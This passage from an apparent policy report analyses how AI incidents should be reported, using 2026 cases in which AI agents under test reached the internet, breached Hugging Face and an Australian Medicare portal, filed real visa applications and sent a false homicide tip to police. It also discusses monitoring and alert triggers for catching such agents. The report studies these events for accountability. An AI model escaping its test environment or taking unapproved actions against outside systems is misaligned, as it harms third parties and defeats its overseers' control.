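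The government also has to be able to judge what it receives. Executive Order 14409 provides for classified tests of AI models and the selection of "trusted partners". A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* argues that nobody with the right technical expertise is in place to catch errors, and that there are no established criteria for choosing the partners. It recommends that federally funded research centres assess the standards for these tests and that NIST publish selection criteria. Any system that notifies some organisations before others needs such criteria, because without them early warning could depend on political or commercial connections.

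### Reporting under the ten US practices

The last three of the ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 deal with who should hear about a control incident. As the National Law Review summarises them, the operator should:

- notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target, and give their security staff a timeline and transcripts
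- share lessons with the other companies involved, such as model developers, testers and infrastructure providers
- make any report that the law requires, including reports of cybersecurity incidents to CISA and law enforcement
- voluntarily tell NIST's AI centre and the NSA's AI security centre about incidents and near-misses, including what the agent did without permission and why.

The final practice is to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

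Also notifying parties that were not the final target is considerably better than notifying the main victim alone. If an agent passes through a small company's server on its way to a bank, the small company may still need to replace stolen passwords. The transcripts are also useful because security staff can use them to see which files the agent opened. Other developers would learn little about why the agent left its task if they received an ordinary security report that covered only the damage.

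The practices tell operators to inform an affected outside company, but they are voluntary, so the company can't insist on being told. TechRadar's contributor argues that the practices leave victims exposed because they are written for organisations that train, test or use agents. They don't teach an outside company how to detect an agent or preserve evidence, but this is a smaller weakness than their being voluntary.

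MeriTalk reports that NIST plans further guidance on what AI incident reports should contain and how organisations should share them. Participants in NIST's May workshop also called for contracts that specify who must give notice of an incident, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Such clauses would help a hospital that bought an AI system through a reseller and has no direct contact with the developer, but not the payroll company in the invented case, which had no contract with anyone involved in the test.

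### Announcements and duties in the United States

On 4 October 2026, President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, and gave it 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to submit recommendations. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force.

That month, after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent false submissions to public bodies, the task force declared that notifying others and repairing the harm was a national security duty. Companies had to report incidents immediately and work with the affected institutions, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The task force said it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs, but it named no penalties. It was also unclear how the government would check compliance, according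 to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

The task force's statement may still influence companies that want good relations with the government, but a court can't fine a company merely for ignoring it. Penalties require a law, or a rule that an agency has the legal power to make.

Clayton's remarks also suggest that the policy was unfinished. In an interview on 17 October, he said that the government should be the "cop on the beat" and that developers were responsible if their products hacked other people's websites. But he also said that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He said a central priority was to establish a process for companies and agencies to identify harm and coordinate their responses.

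The companies had already signed a voluntary accord with the White House at the end of September, which Trump called "morally binding". They promised to set up internal teams to monitor their models' capabilities, and to appoint outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the work. After further talks with the government, they agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year and to convene the committee by 31 January 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Auditors may find incidents that a company has missed or hidden, but appointing them doesn't by itself oblige anyone to tell the victims.

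Congress could create a duty to report. In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), to improve the tracking and processing of AI security and safety incidents. Until Congress does create such a duty, developers' reporting duties come mainly from state laws with narrow triggers, such as California's SB 53, and from general laws on cybersecurity and data breaches.

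### Australia's plans

On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour by their models and cyber incidents. The announcement followed a review of an OpenAI agent's entry into a government health portal. Albanese also promised a regulator that could independently test models and enforce "significant penalties", according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

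The review's wording was more cautious than Albanese's. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting within set periods, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which cites The Guardian. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but that does not itself require anyone to report incidents. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, and Parliament could still change who has to report, what they report and how quickly.

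The government is considering six obligations for AI companies:

- keep safety controls in place throughout a model's development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- notify the government promptly of incidents
- allow independent assessments of models
- publish safety frameworks
- respond to changes in standards and rules.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian Parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report data breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that such reporting was currently voluntary. Their support makes a law more likely, but the government proposes a broader duty to report misaligned behaviour, which could apply even if an agent took no data.

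The table compares the main measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Who should be told | Legal status | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten US practices | Affected parties, federal agencies and, where appropriate, the public | Voluntary | None |
| White House accord | The promised auditors and committee oversee companies' controls | Voluntary | None |
| Super Intelligence Force statement | The government and affected institutions | Announced as a duty, with no stated means of enforcement | None named |
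| Australian plan | The government | Bill due in 2027 | Promised, but no amount reported |

### Penalties or protection

According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, companies may keep quiet because they fear leaked trade secrets, damaged reputations and action by regulators. Some finders also face legal risks. If a model works out classified information about nuclear weapons, a tester who prompted it could break the law by receiving the answer. Confirming that a model can help make an illegal substance might require someone to make it. Employees may have signed agreements that forbid them to speak.

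A developer has more reason to report if it is penalized for staying silent or protected from the harm that reporting would cause it. In the coordinator's case, reporting costs the developer $200,000 in reputational harm, and the developer would bear $300,000 of the $3 million loss. After the monitor's flag, the probability of danger is 13.9%. Reporting therefore saves the developer about $42,000 on average, which leaves it about $158,000 worse off than if it had stayed silent.

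Suppose a law covers the event and the penalty for not reporting it is $1 million, the maximum in California. The penalty makes reporting worthwhile only if the developer expects at least a 16% chance of getting caught. If confidentiality rules halve the cost of reporting, a 6% chance is enough. Penalties and confidentiality rules therefore work better together than either does alone.

If the law punishes a company only for hiding incidents it knows about, the company may avoid looking for them. Audits and required monitoring reduce that temptation. Australia's review also recommended considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. This could encourage better precautions, but a developer might hesitate to send a report that prosecutors could use against it.

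The remedy is to protect the report while still holding the company liable for the incident. A law could bar regulators and private parties from using a prompt report as evidence, but let them prove what happened from logs and witnesses. If reporting removed all liability, companies would have a strong reason to report but less reason to contain their agents, and victims would bear their own losses. It would also be hard to reconcile with Clayton's position that developers are responsible for what their products do.

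The proposal recommends narrower protections. It would exempt trade secrets from public records requests and protect whistleblowers from retaliation. It would model the rules for sharing information on a 2015 US law that shields companies when they share details of cyber threats in the approved way. It also calls for penalties for missing or inaccurate reports and ways to check that reports are complete.

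### One coordinator or several

With a single coordinator, a finder knows where to send a report, companies can use one form, and staff can see connections between cases. In the invented case, the coordinator linked the payroll company to the hospital because it could ask other developers about the same contractor. If each report went at random to one of four offices, two related reports would reach the same office 25% of the time, and three related reports would all reach the same office about 6% of the time.

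US developers already have several places to report. The ten practices mention CISA, law enforcement, NIST and the NSA, and the state laws add their own offices. Having several recipients can help if one is slow or ignores a warning. But if they don't share what they receive, the developer has to repeat its report and each office sees only part of the pattern.

The proposal would centralise reporting but leave the response to specialised agencies. It treats the central office as a minimum, so a developer that knew the right person at a health agency could still call them directly. This division is sensible because a coordinator needs to know when two power grids have received the same warning, but can do so without knowing how to repair a grid.

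It is less clear where the office should be. Kraprayoon and colleagues chose the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, partly because it already received test results under a 2023 executive order. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the bureau has lost much of this advantage. CISA has more experience of sharing urgent warnings with private companies. NIST has AI expertise, and companies may speak to it more freely because it is not a regulator. If no agency takes on the role, an independent body such as the research organisation MITRE could, though it might need legal protection from competition claims before passing information between developers.

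A central office would also hold a collection of the most dangerous findings about AI models, which would make it an attractive target for spies. It should therefore collect only what it needs, keep the most sensitive details separate and send recipients no more than they can use.

### Private notice and public notice

Early private notice gives defenders time, but it also lets companies and officials hide their mistakes. People who aren't notified can't protect themselves or question whether the response is adequate. A finder who distrusts the private channel may publish everything at once, including details that help attackers. The proposal therefore asks developers to tell independent researchers how they will handle a report and how soon they will reply.

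The coordinator can reduce the risk of indefinite secrecy by setting a publication date when it receives the report. It could postpone publication only for a stated reason, such as unfinished repairs to a water system, and someone outside the coordinator and the developer should have to approve repeated delays. If the information leaks or attackers begin to use the capability, the coordinator should warn the public sooner, because secrecy has then lost most of its value.

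The coordinator can also publish a warning in stages. An early notice could tell hospitals to replace certain passwords without explaining how an agent obtained them. Once they have done so, a fuller account would let outsiders judge the developer's conduct. The early notice gives up some secrecy, but that may be worthwhile if thousands of organisations need to act and the coordinator can't contact them individually.

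### The right of affected parties to be told

When an agent has entered a known organisation's systems, the developer should tell that organisation at the same time as the coordinator. The organisation may be the only one able to replace its passwords or find out what the agent changed, and withholding the news doesn't protect it because it is already exposed. The developer needn't confirm harm first, since a private notice is worth sending even when the probability of harm is low.

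Prompt notice also preserves evidence. If the payroll company deletes access records after 30 days but hears about the agent after 60, it may never learn which files the agent opened. The TechRadar article advises companies to keep such records for longer, because developers have sometimes taken months to discover or disclose an incident. This advice is useful for a large company, but a small one may lack the money or staff to follow it, and had no say in whether the test took place.

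The measures announced in 2026 give affected parties little they could enforce. The US practices call for developers to notify them, but this is voluntary. The reported Australian obligations refer to notifying the government. If a law requires notice only to an authority, the victim depends on that authority to pass the warning on, and officials may delay because they are still investigating. Data-breach laws help when certain personal information leaks, but an agent can also alter a company's software or use its computers without taking personal information.

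A law could close this gap by requiring the developer to notify any organisation whose systems its agent entered without permission. The notice should state when the agent was there, which accounts and files it used, what the developer has done to stop it and whom to contact. The organisation should also have a right to the relevant logs, with other victims' details removed. If the developer can't identify the owner of a system, the coordinator could ask the company that hosts it to pass on the notice.

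The recipient may then have to warn others. A hospital can't keep an incident secret from patients whose appointments or records it affects just because a developer wants more time. The coordinator can ask the hospital to withhold technical details that would help another attacker, but the hospital must be free to tell its patients what they need to do.

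## How long notification took in the incidents of 2026

Developers, victims and governments have published enough dates about the incidents of 2026 to show how long many of the warnings took. The table gives the detection and notification lags where the dates allow, and uses a range if only the month of an event is public.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Affected party told | Government told | Made public | Detection lag | Notification lag |
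|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days | Same day |
| OpenAI agent enters Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September (the victim was a government agency) | 24 September | At most 55 days | At least 29 days |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, but one not reached by 30 July | Unknown | 30 July | 85–114 days for the earliest | 3 days for two of the three |
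| Anthropic model breaches a fourth organisation | January | August | Unknown | Unknown | September | 6–8 months | Unknown |
| Anthropic model files US visa applications | One in May, 19 in August (year unconfirmed) | Probably late September | 8 October | 8 October | 9 October | 4–5 months for the May application | Roughly 1–2 weeks |
| Anthropic model sends false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 7 October (police), 9 October (federal task force) | 9 October | 72 days | 9 days |
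| Agents exceed limits in UK AI Security Institute tests | 25–28 July | Unknown | Unknown | The institute is part of the government | 4 August | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google model enters three companies' systems | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September, after a press report | Unknown | Unknown |

The Medicare dates come mainly from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The documents date the breach to the early hours of 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

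The dates in the visa case are less certain. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports 19 applications in August and one in May but gives no year. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the August batch to 2025, which would mean it went undetected for more than a year. The discovery date is inferred from a government statement that Anthropic found a group of such incidents in late September (quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

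### Most of the delay came before discovery

In the four cases with the clearest dates, developers took longer to notice what their agents had done than to tell anyone about it. Philadelphia's police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" a false homicide tip submitted by an Anthropic model, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Of the 81 days between the tip and the notice, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. In the Medicare portal case, about 55 of the 84 days passed before the developer knew what had happened.

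Even if both developers had given notice within 72 hours of discovery, the period in New York's new law, the Medicare notice would have come after about 58 days instead of 84, and the police notice after 75 instead of 81. If they had instead discovered each event within a week but taken as long as they did to give notice, the Medicare notice would have come after 36 days and the police notice after 16.

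Anthropic's three breaches show that much of the delay in detecting a breach can come from not looking for it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. That same day, Anthropic found signs that models might have reached the internet and stopped all its cyber evaluations. It had identified all three breaches by the next day, in a review that covered 141,006 test runs. Evidence of the earliest breach had existed since April.

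In the invented payroll case, any contact between an agent under test and an outside system raises an alert. That rule would have triggered an alert in April. Either Anthropic or Irregular, the company whose test environment Anthropic was using, could have supplied the evidence from network logs or test records. The rule would also have raised few false alarms, because the tests were meant to have no internet access. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

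A later search is a weaker safeguard because it depends on having all the records. Anthropic's first review missed a separate batch, which the company found in August while compiling material for METR's independent investigation. That batch contained the fourth breach, from January, according to SecurityWeek. The public and the organisations affected by the other three breaches had learned of them before Anthropic knew its list was incomplete.

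The victims seldom recognised the incidents themselves. Two organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Australia's government also missed the breach of its own portal, and it has promised to examine why. In Philadelphia, a spam filter stopped the false tip on the day it arrived, but the police had no reason to suspect an AI developer. Only Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it before the developer knew that it was responsible.

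That announcement helped OpenAI recognise the attack as its own, and OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic's review. After the attack, OpenAI also began searching its earlier records and found the Medicare breach. Anthropic later widened its review and found the visa applications and the police tip. No alert at the time revealed the Medicare breach or most of Anthropic's cases; they were found because of an incident elsewhere.

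### Tests that allow internet access

A rule that raises an alert whenever an agent contacts an outside system doesn't work for every test. The Medicare agent needed public websites to research government health spending, so the rule would have raised alerts even when the agent was doing its job properly.

A better trigger for these tests is an attempt to get non-public data. According to the tabled documents, the agent tried and failed to get such data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before it turned to the Medicare portal. The failed attempt was a near-miss, and OpenAI's records of the run contained evidence of it. An alert to a person might not have prevented the breach, because the agent could have moved on before anyone read it. An automatic stop could have prevented it, and even a slow alert could have led to its discovery in June instead of August.

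Such a trigger has to be automatic and very accurate. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs. A monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless run in a million would still produce about 1,000 false alarms for every billion runs. OpenAI would need a second check to separate these from real incidents before telling anyone outside the company.

The visa applications and the police tip need a different trigger: submitting a form to a live government website. That trigger would have fired on the day of each submission, based on Anthropic's test records. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) argues that the visa case looks like a control incident under the US definition, because the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but submitted the real one.

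The police tip is harder to classify. According to Geo News, the model had been told not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but it had not been explicitly barred from submitting forms. Someone applying the US definition strictly could say the model broke no clear limit. The form trigger avoids that argument, although it would also flag harmless submissions. A rule requiring serious harm would not have triggered an alert in either case, because the State Department processed none of the applications and the tip never reached investigators.

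Anthropic's slowness in finding these cases is partly justified, because it searched first for incidents as severe as the July breaches and only then for lesser ones, which is a sensible order when the records are long. The delay is therefore little evidence of how fast it would find a serious breach today, but it does show that Anthropic lacked a working alert for the behaviour in these cases. The company has since turned off internet access in all internal tests of its models until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

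The UK AI Security Institute published its findings seven to ten days after the runs in which its agents exceeded their limits. The model was Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These tests deliberately allowed internet access, so the alert trigger should again have been narrower than outside contact, such as any unapproved action directed at a real project or person. The institute's own records could have triggered that alert during the runs. The delay may have been short partly because there were only 122 runs, whose records investigators can read far more easily than those of billions. But the public report alone isn't enough to judge how well the institute's alerts worked without knowing when the problem was discovered and when the people affected were notified.

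### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after its staff had already noticed several signs of trouble. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the internal network. Responders traced it to a cyber evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
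- On 5 July, another alert led responders to evidence that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline that day and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

Based on evidence from OpenAI's own staff, an outside-contact rule would have fired around 26 May, about 46 days before the attack began. The events of 5 July, six days before the attack, would have met the October definition of a control incident, which did not yet exist. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July. A working contact alert could have stopped them in the three days before the attack, but the next alert in OpenAI's account came on 19 July.

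These were failures to escalate. OpenAI's staff had seen each warning, but according to its report, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not recognize the significance of what the agents were doing. OpenAI also missed the pattern because it treated each event as a separate fault to repair. The three warnings involved the same internal service, so they were not independent evidence. But the agents' return to the internet two days after a repair was new information because it showed that the repair had not solved the problem.

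The warnings look clearer in hindsight. Outsiders can't calculate how strong they were without knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. The cost-loss rule still favours a pause after 5 July, because keeping one set of evaluations switched off for longer is a minor setback compared with a breach of another company. It is less clear that OpenAI could have warned Hugging Face by then. Some of the May activity involved Hugging Face accounts, but OpenAI reports no evidence connecting it to the July attack. An early alert would probably have helped more by stopping the tests than by giving Hugging Face time to prepare.

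The evidence for this part of the timeline comes mostly from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, published an analysis of the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore can't confirm how staff handled the signals in May and June, or how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible.

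That discovery was partly luck, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to make it if the agents had stopped on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. The alert on 19 July concerned new activity inside OpenAI's systems, not the attack itself. While investigating it, OpenAI found some of Hugging Face's login details and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. Willison (2026) describes this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

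### Delays after discovery

Once OpenAI had made the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after. It was much slower with the Medicare portal, where at least 29 days passed between discovery and notice. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish its investigation and then give agencies a detailed account. The company now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better.

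Under the rule in the invented case, OpenAI would have sent notice in August, as soon as it knew that its agent had entered the portal. The message needed only the date, the affected system and a contact, and OpenAI could have sent the other details later.

The extra time didn't produce a reliable account either. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed login credentials. But its later statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. A recipient who relied on the email would have had less reason to replace the credentials. A short notice in August that listed credential access as unknown would have been faster and safer.

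OpenAI also sent the email to an unsuitable address, one that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides for security tips from the public. The email's subject was a "security vulnerability". The agency had security analysts on duty around the clock but checked this inbox only once a day. The email arrived at 2:42 am on Thursday 10 September, and nobody began to assess it until 2:12 pm on Friday, about 35 hours later. Staff started validating it on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday.

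Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, that same Tuesday. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until nine days after the email arrived. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, even though the email had offered a briefing. The public learned of the breach on 24 September, two weeks after the email and 98 days after the event.

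The notification lag excludes these last two weeks because it is measured only until the notice is sent. For an urgent alert, a developer should also measure the time until someone able to act has read it. A phone call to the agency's security centre might have saved a day and a half. A clear statement that an AI agent had already entered the system might have moved the case up the queue.

Anthropic told the organisations affected by its July breaches three days after finding them, with a weekend in between. It took nine days to tell the police about a false tip that one of its testing processes had sent them, which it discovered on 28 September, the day OpenAI published its apology to Australia. Anthropic stopped the testing process, which prevented a repeat but did not warn the police that the tip was false. The police could have deleted the tip after a one-line notice, and the delay did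 no harm only because a spam filter had caught it.

Google's case can't be assigned to either kind of failure. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* reports that a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test in May, and that Google was at least the fourth major developer to acknowledge such a case in 2026. Google confirmed the incident in September, after a press report. Google may have known for months, or it may have told the companies promptly without disclosing the incident publicly. If the test was meant to be closed, an outside-contact rule would have been triggered in May, based on evidence held by Google or whoever ran the test for it.

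### A median of 70 days

Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a larger ledger of publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, it listed 59 incidents as of 30 October, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. By the same measure, the police tip took 83 days and OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face took 10.

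This is a vendor's count of public cases, so it leaves out incidents that companies never disclosed, and the median can't show how long a typical incident stays hidden. The closing date also biases the ledger toward quick disclosures. An incident on 1 September was included only if someone disclosed it within 59 days, so every September case in the ledger falls below the median, and slower ones will appear later, if at all. But the reviews that followed the Hugging Face attack may have pushed the median up, because they revealed many old incidents at once.

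The median also measures the time until public disclosure, which can be much longer than the time until the victim is told. Hal Lonas, the chief technology officer of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years", though he accepted that the right interval depends on the type of incident and how long repairs take. A 70-day delay might be reasonable if the developer told the affected organisations on the first day and they needed the time for repairs, but it would be indefensible if they first read about the breach in the news.

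Disclosures also tended to leave out what other organisations need to protect themselves. Only 24% fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version involved. Without the model and version, a company could not tell from the disclosure whether it was using the same model.

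## When the danger lies in a competitor's system

In most of the incidents of 2026, the records that could have triggered an alert belonged to the developer whose agent had acted outside its limits. Sometimes a competitor gets the first evidence instead. The competitor may understand the danger better than any official would, but it gains if customers and regulators lose confidence in its rival.

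### How a company finds out

A company may learn of a danger in a rival's product by testing it or being harmed by it. Hugging Face, itself an AI company, discovered the July attack because it was the victim. This evidence is first-hand, and the company can show others its logs or repeat its test. But tests of a public product reveal little about the models a rival uses only internally.

A company may also hear about a danger from people with inside knowledge of a competitor. Staff move between AI companies, and the companies share evaluators. METR investigated Anthropic's incidents, and it is one of four organisations that OpenAI chose in November 2026 to assess its models from the inside, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Insiders can reveal dangers that no outside test would find. But the company they tell often can't check what they say, and they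 may be breaking a promise of confidentiality by saying it.

The third source is the company's own results. If its newest model can exploit software flaws without help, rivals with similar methods and computing power will probably soon have one that can too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reasoned similarly in August when he spoke of the need to "prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. An alert based on this reasoning accuses nobody, so it avoids most of the legal problems that come with naming a rival.

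It also gives defenders a rough idea of how long they have. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so its developer can't recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. In the cyber scenario described earlier, defenders had twelve months before a hostile country caught up, and needed eleven for reporting, checking and repairs. With only four months, they would finish seven months late, so they would have to start repairing the worst flaws before anyone had finished checking the report.

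Four months is an average, so a particular capability may spread faster or slower, and another closed developer may have it sooner. Defenders can gain time if the developer warns them before release. If the four months are counted from release and the developer finds the capability two months before release, an immediate alert gives defenders six months. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the period before such capabilities spread a "defender's window" and urges governments to help defenders use it.

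### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to stay silent

Critics have a simpler motive to suspect when a developer warns about a rival's system than when it warns about its own. A false alarm that delays the rival's launch by a few weeks could be worth millions of dollars to the developer. Even warnings about a developer's own technology already attract suspicion. An opinion piece in RedState reports that some critics see them as marketing before a stock market listing, or as a bid for rules that only large companies can afford. The writer's own theory is that the companies want protection from liability, though he concedes that there is scant evidence of such an arrangement.

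A company that finds a danger in a rival's system also has reasons to stay silent. The rival might sue, or cut off the access that the company needs for its tests. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access to its Claude models over alleged breaches of its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. The dispute shows that a developer can cut off a competitor's access, although it was not about a safety warning.

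A company that reports a rival also invites questions about itself, and few developers would want officials to count their incidents. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

Suppose two developers each know about an incident at the other. A company loses 5 units when its own incident becomes public and gains 2 in new customers when a rival's does. If one reports the other and the other retaliates, each ends up 3 worse off. Both do better by keeping quiet, so the people at risk don't learn of either incident.

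### What a biased report is worth

Suppose a coordinator puts the probability that a rival's system poses a particular danger at 1%. If a careful company's reports have the same 80% hit rate and 5% false-positive rate as the monitor, a report from that company would raise the probability to 13.9%, as the monitor's flag did.

Now suppose self-interest leads the company to report 30% of harmless cases. Out of 10,000 cases, it would report 80 of the 100 real dangers and 2,970 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 80 of its 3,050 reports would be right, so a report would raise the probability of a real danger from 1% to just 2.6%.

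Even so, the coordinator shouldn't discard the report. A probability of 2.6% still justifies a quiet notice, though it is far below the 33% needed for an emergency response. If a neutral tester with the monitor's error rates confirms the biased report, the probability rises to 30%, and a second independent confirmation raises it to 87%. A careful company's report would have reached 72% after one confirmation, so the coordinator needs roughly one extra test because of the bias.

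Fear of retaliation distorts the evidence in the other direction, because frightened companies leave real dangers unreported. When a careful reporter stays silent, the probability of danger falls from 1% to 0.21%. If the company is so afraid that it reports only 40% of real dangers, its silence lowers the probability only to 0.63%, so an absence of reports should give a coordinator little reassurance.

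### What the law allows companies to tell each other

Competition law mainly targets agreements between rivals and exchanges that help them coordinate. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers looser forms of coordination, and its examples of prohibited conduct include limits on "technical development".

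Neither stops a company from telling a competitor that its product is dangerous. In a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns, because the information is technical and very different from prices or business plans. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat prices, costs, capacity and future plans as sensitive, and suggest precautions such as combining companies' data or passing it through an independent party. The table applies these principles to AI developers. The actual risk would depend on the facts and the country.

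| What one developer shares with another | Competition risk |
|---|---|
| Logs showing that the other's agent entered its systems | Low |
| Method and results of a safety test on a released model | Low, if they leave out prices and plans |
| How a dangerous capability arose during training | Higher, because it may reveal research plans |
| The launch date of its next model | High |
| A promise to delay its next model if the other does the same | High, unless a law or government decision authorises it |

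*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar division. Test results, incidents and dangerous capabilities would go to governments, other participating developers and independent experts. Details of training and planned uses would go only to governments. The paper acknowledges that the categories overlap, since an advanced alignment method is both a safeguard and a commercially valuable technique.

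A safety purpose doesn't excuse an agreement between competitors to do less. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler, partly in technical meetings, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers that agreed to add no safeguards beyond a common minimum could face the same objection. An agreement to slow down together is also legally risky, but a developer that receives a warning can decide on its own to pause.

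The 2015 US law on sharing cyber threats offers more certainty, because it exempts companies from competition law when they exchange threat indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity. The exemption would cover stolen passwords but probably not a finding about biological weapons. Congress let the law lapse in autumn 2025 and then renewed it only temporarily, so companies also need to check that it is in force.

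Confidentiality agreements restrict staff and evaluators more directly. Many make exceptions for information that is already public or that the law requires someone to disclose. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But a developer may have a dangerous model without breaking any law. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by barring frontier developers from stopping employees who work on the gravest risks from telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Neither law protects an employee who tells a competitor.

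A competitor that receives a tip can also be liable under trade secret law if the tip contains a rival's secret and the competitor has reason to know that the source broke a duty by passing it on. Its lawyers should send the tip to a coordinator or an authority and keep it away from the company's own researchers. Testing a lawfully obtained product to learn how it behaves is not theft of a secret under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, though the product's terms of service may forbid it.

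Defamation law covers false statements of fact that damage a reputation. In the United States, a leading AI developer would probably count as a public figure in a dispute about safety, and would then have to prove that the alert's sender knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. English law is harder on the sender, who generally has to prove that the claim is true or rely on a defence such as public interest, although a company that sues must first show actual or likely serious financial loss. In either country, "the model completed 6 of 20 simulated attacks with these settings" is easier to defend in court than "the model is unsafe", and more useful to people protecting systems from such attacks.

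### When a rival's conduct changes a company's own safeguards

An alert about one developer's system can lead another developer to weaken its own safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, with information to support that claim.

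OpenAI argues that the other system raises the risk that exists regardless of what OpenAI does, so OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve less. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack and 90 of them would use the rival's unguarded model. OpenAI's safeguards could then stop at most 10 of them, but would still inconvenience every legitimate user.

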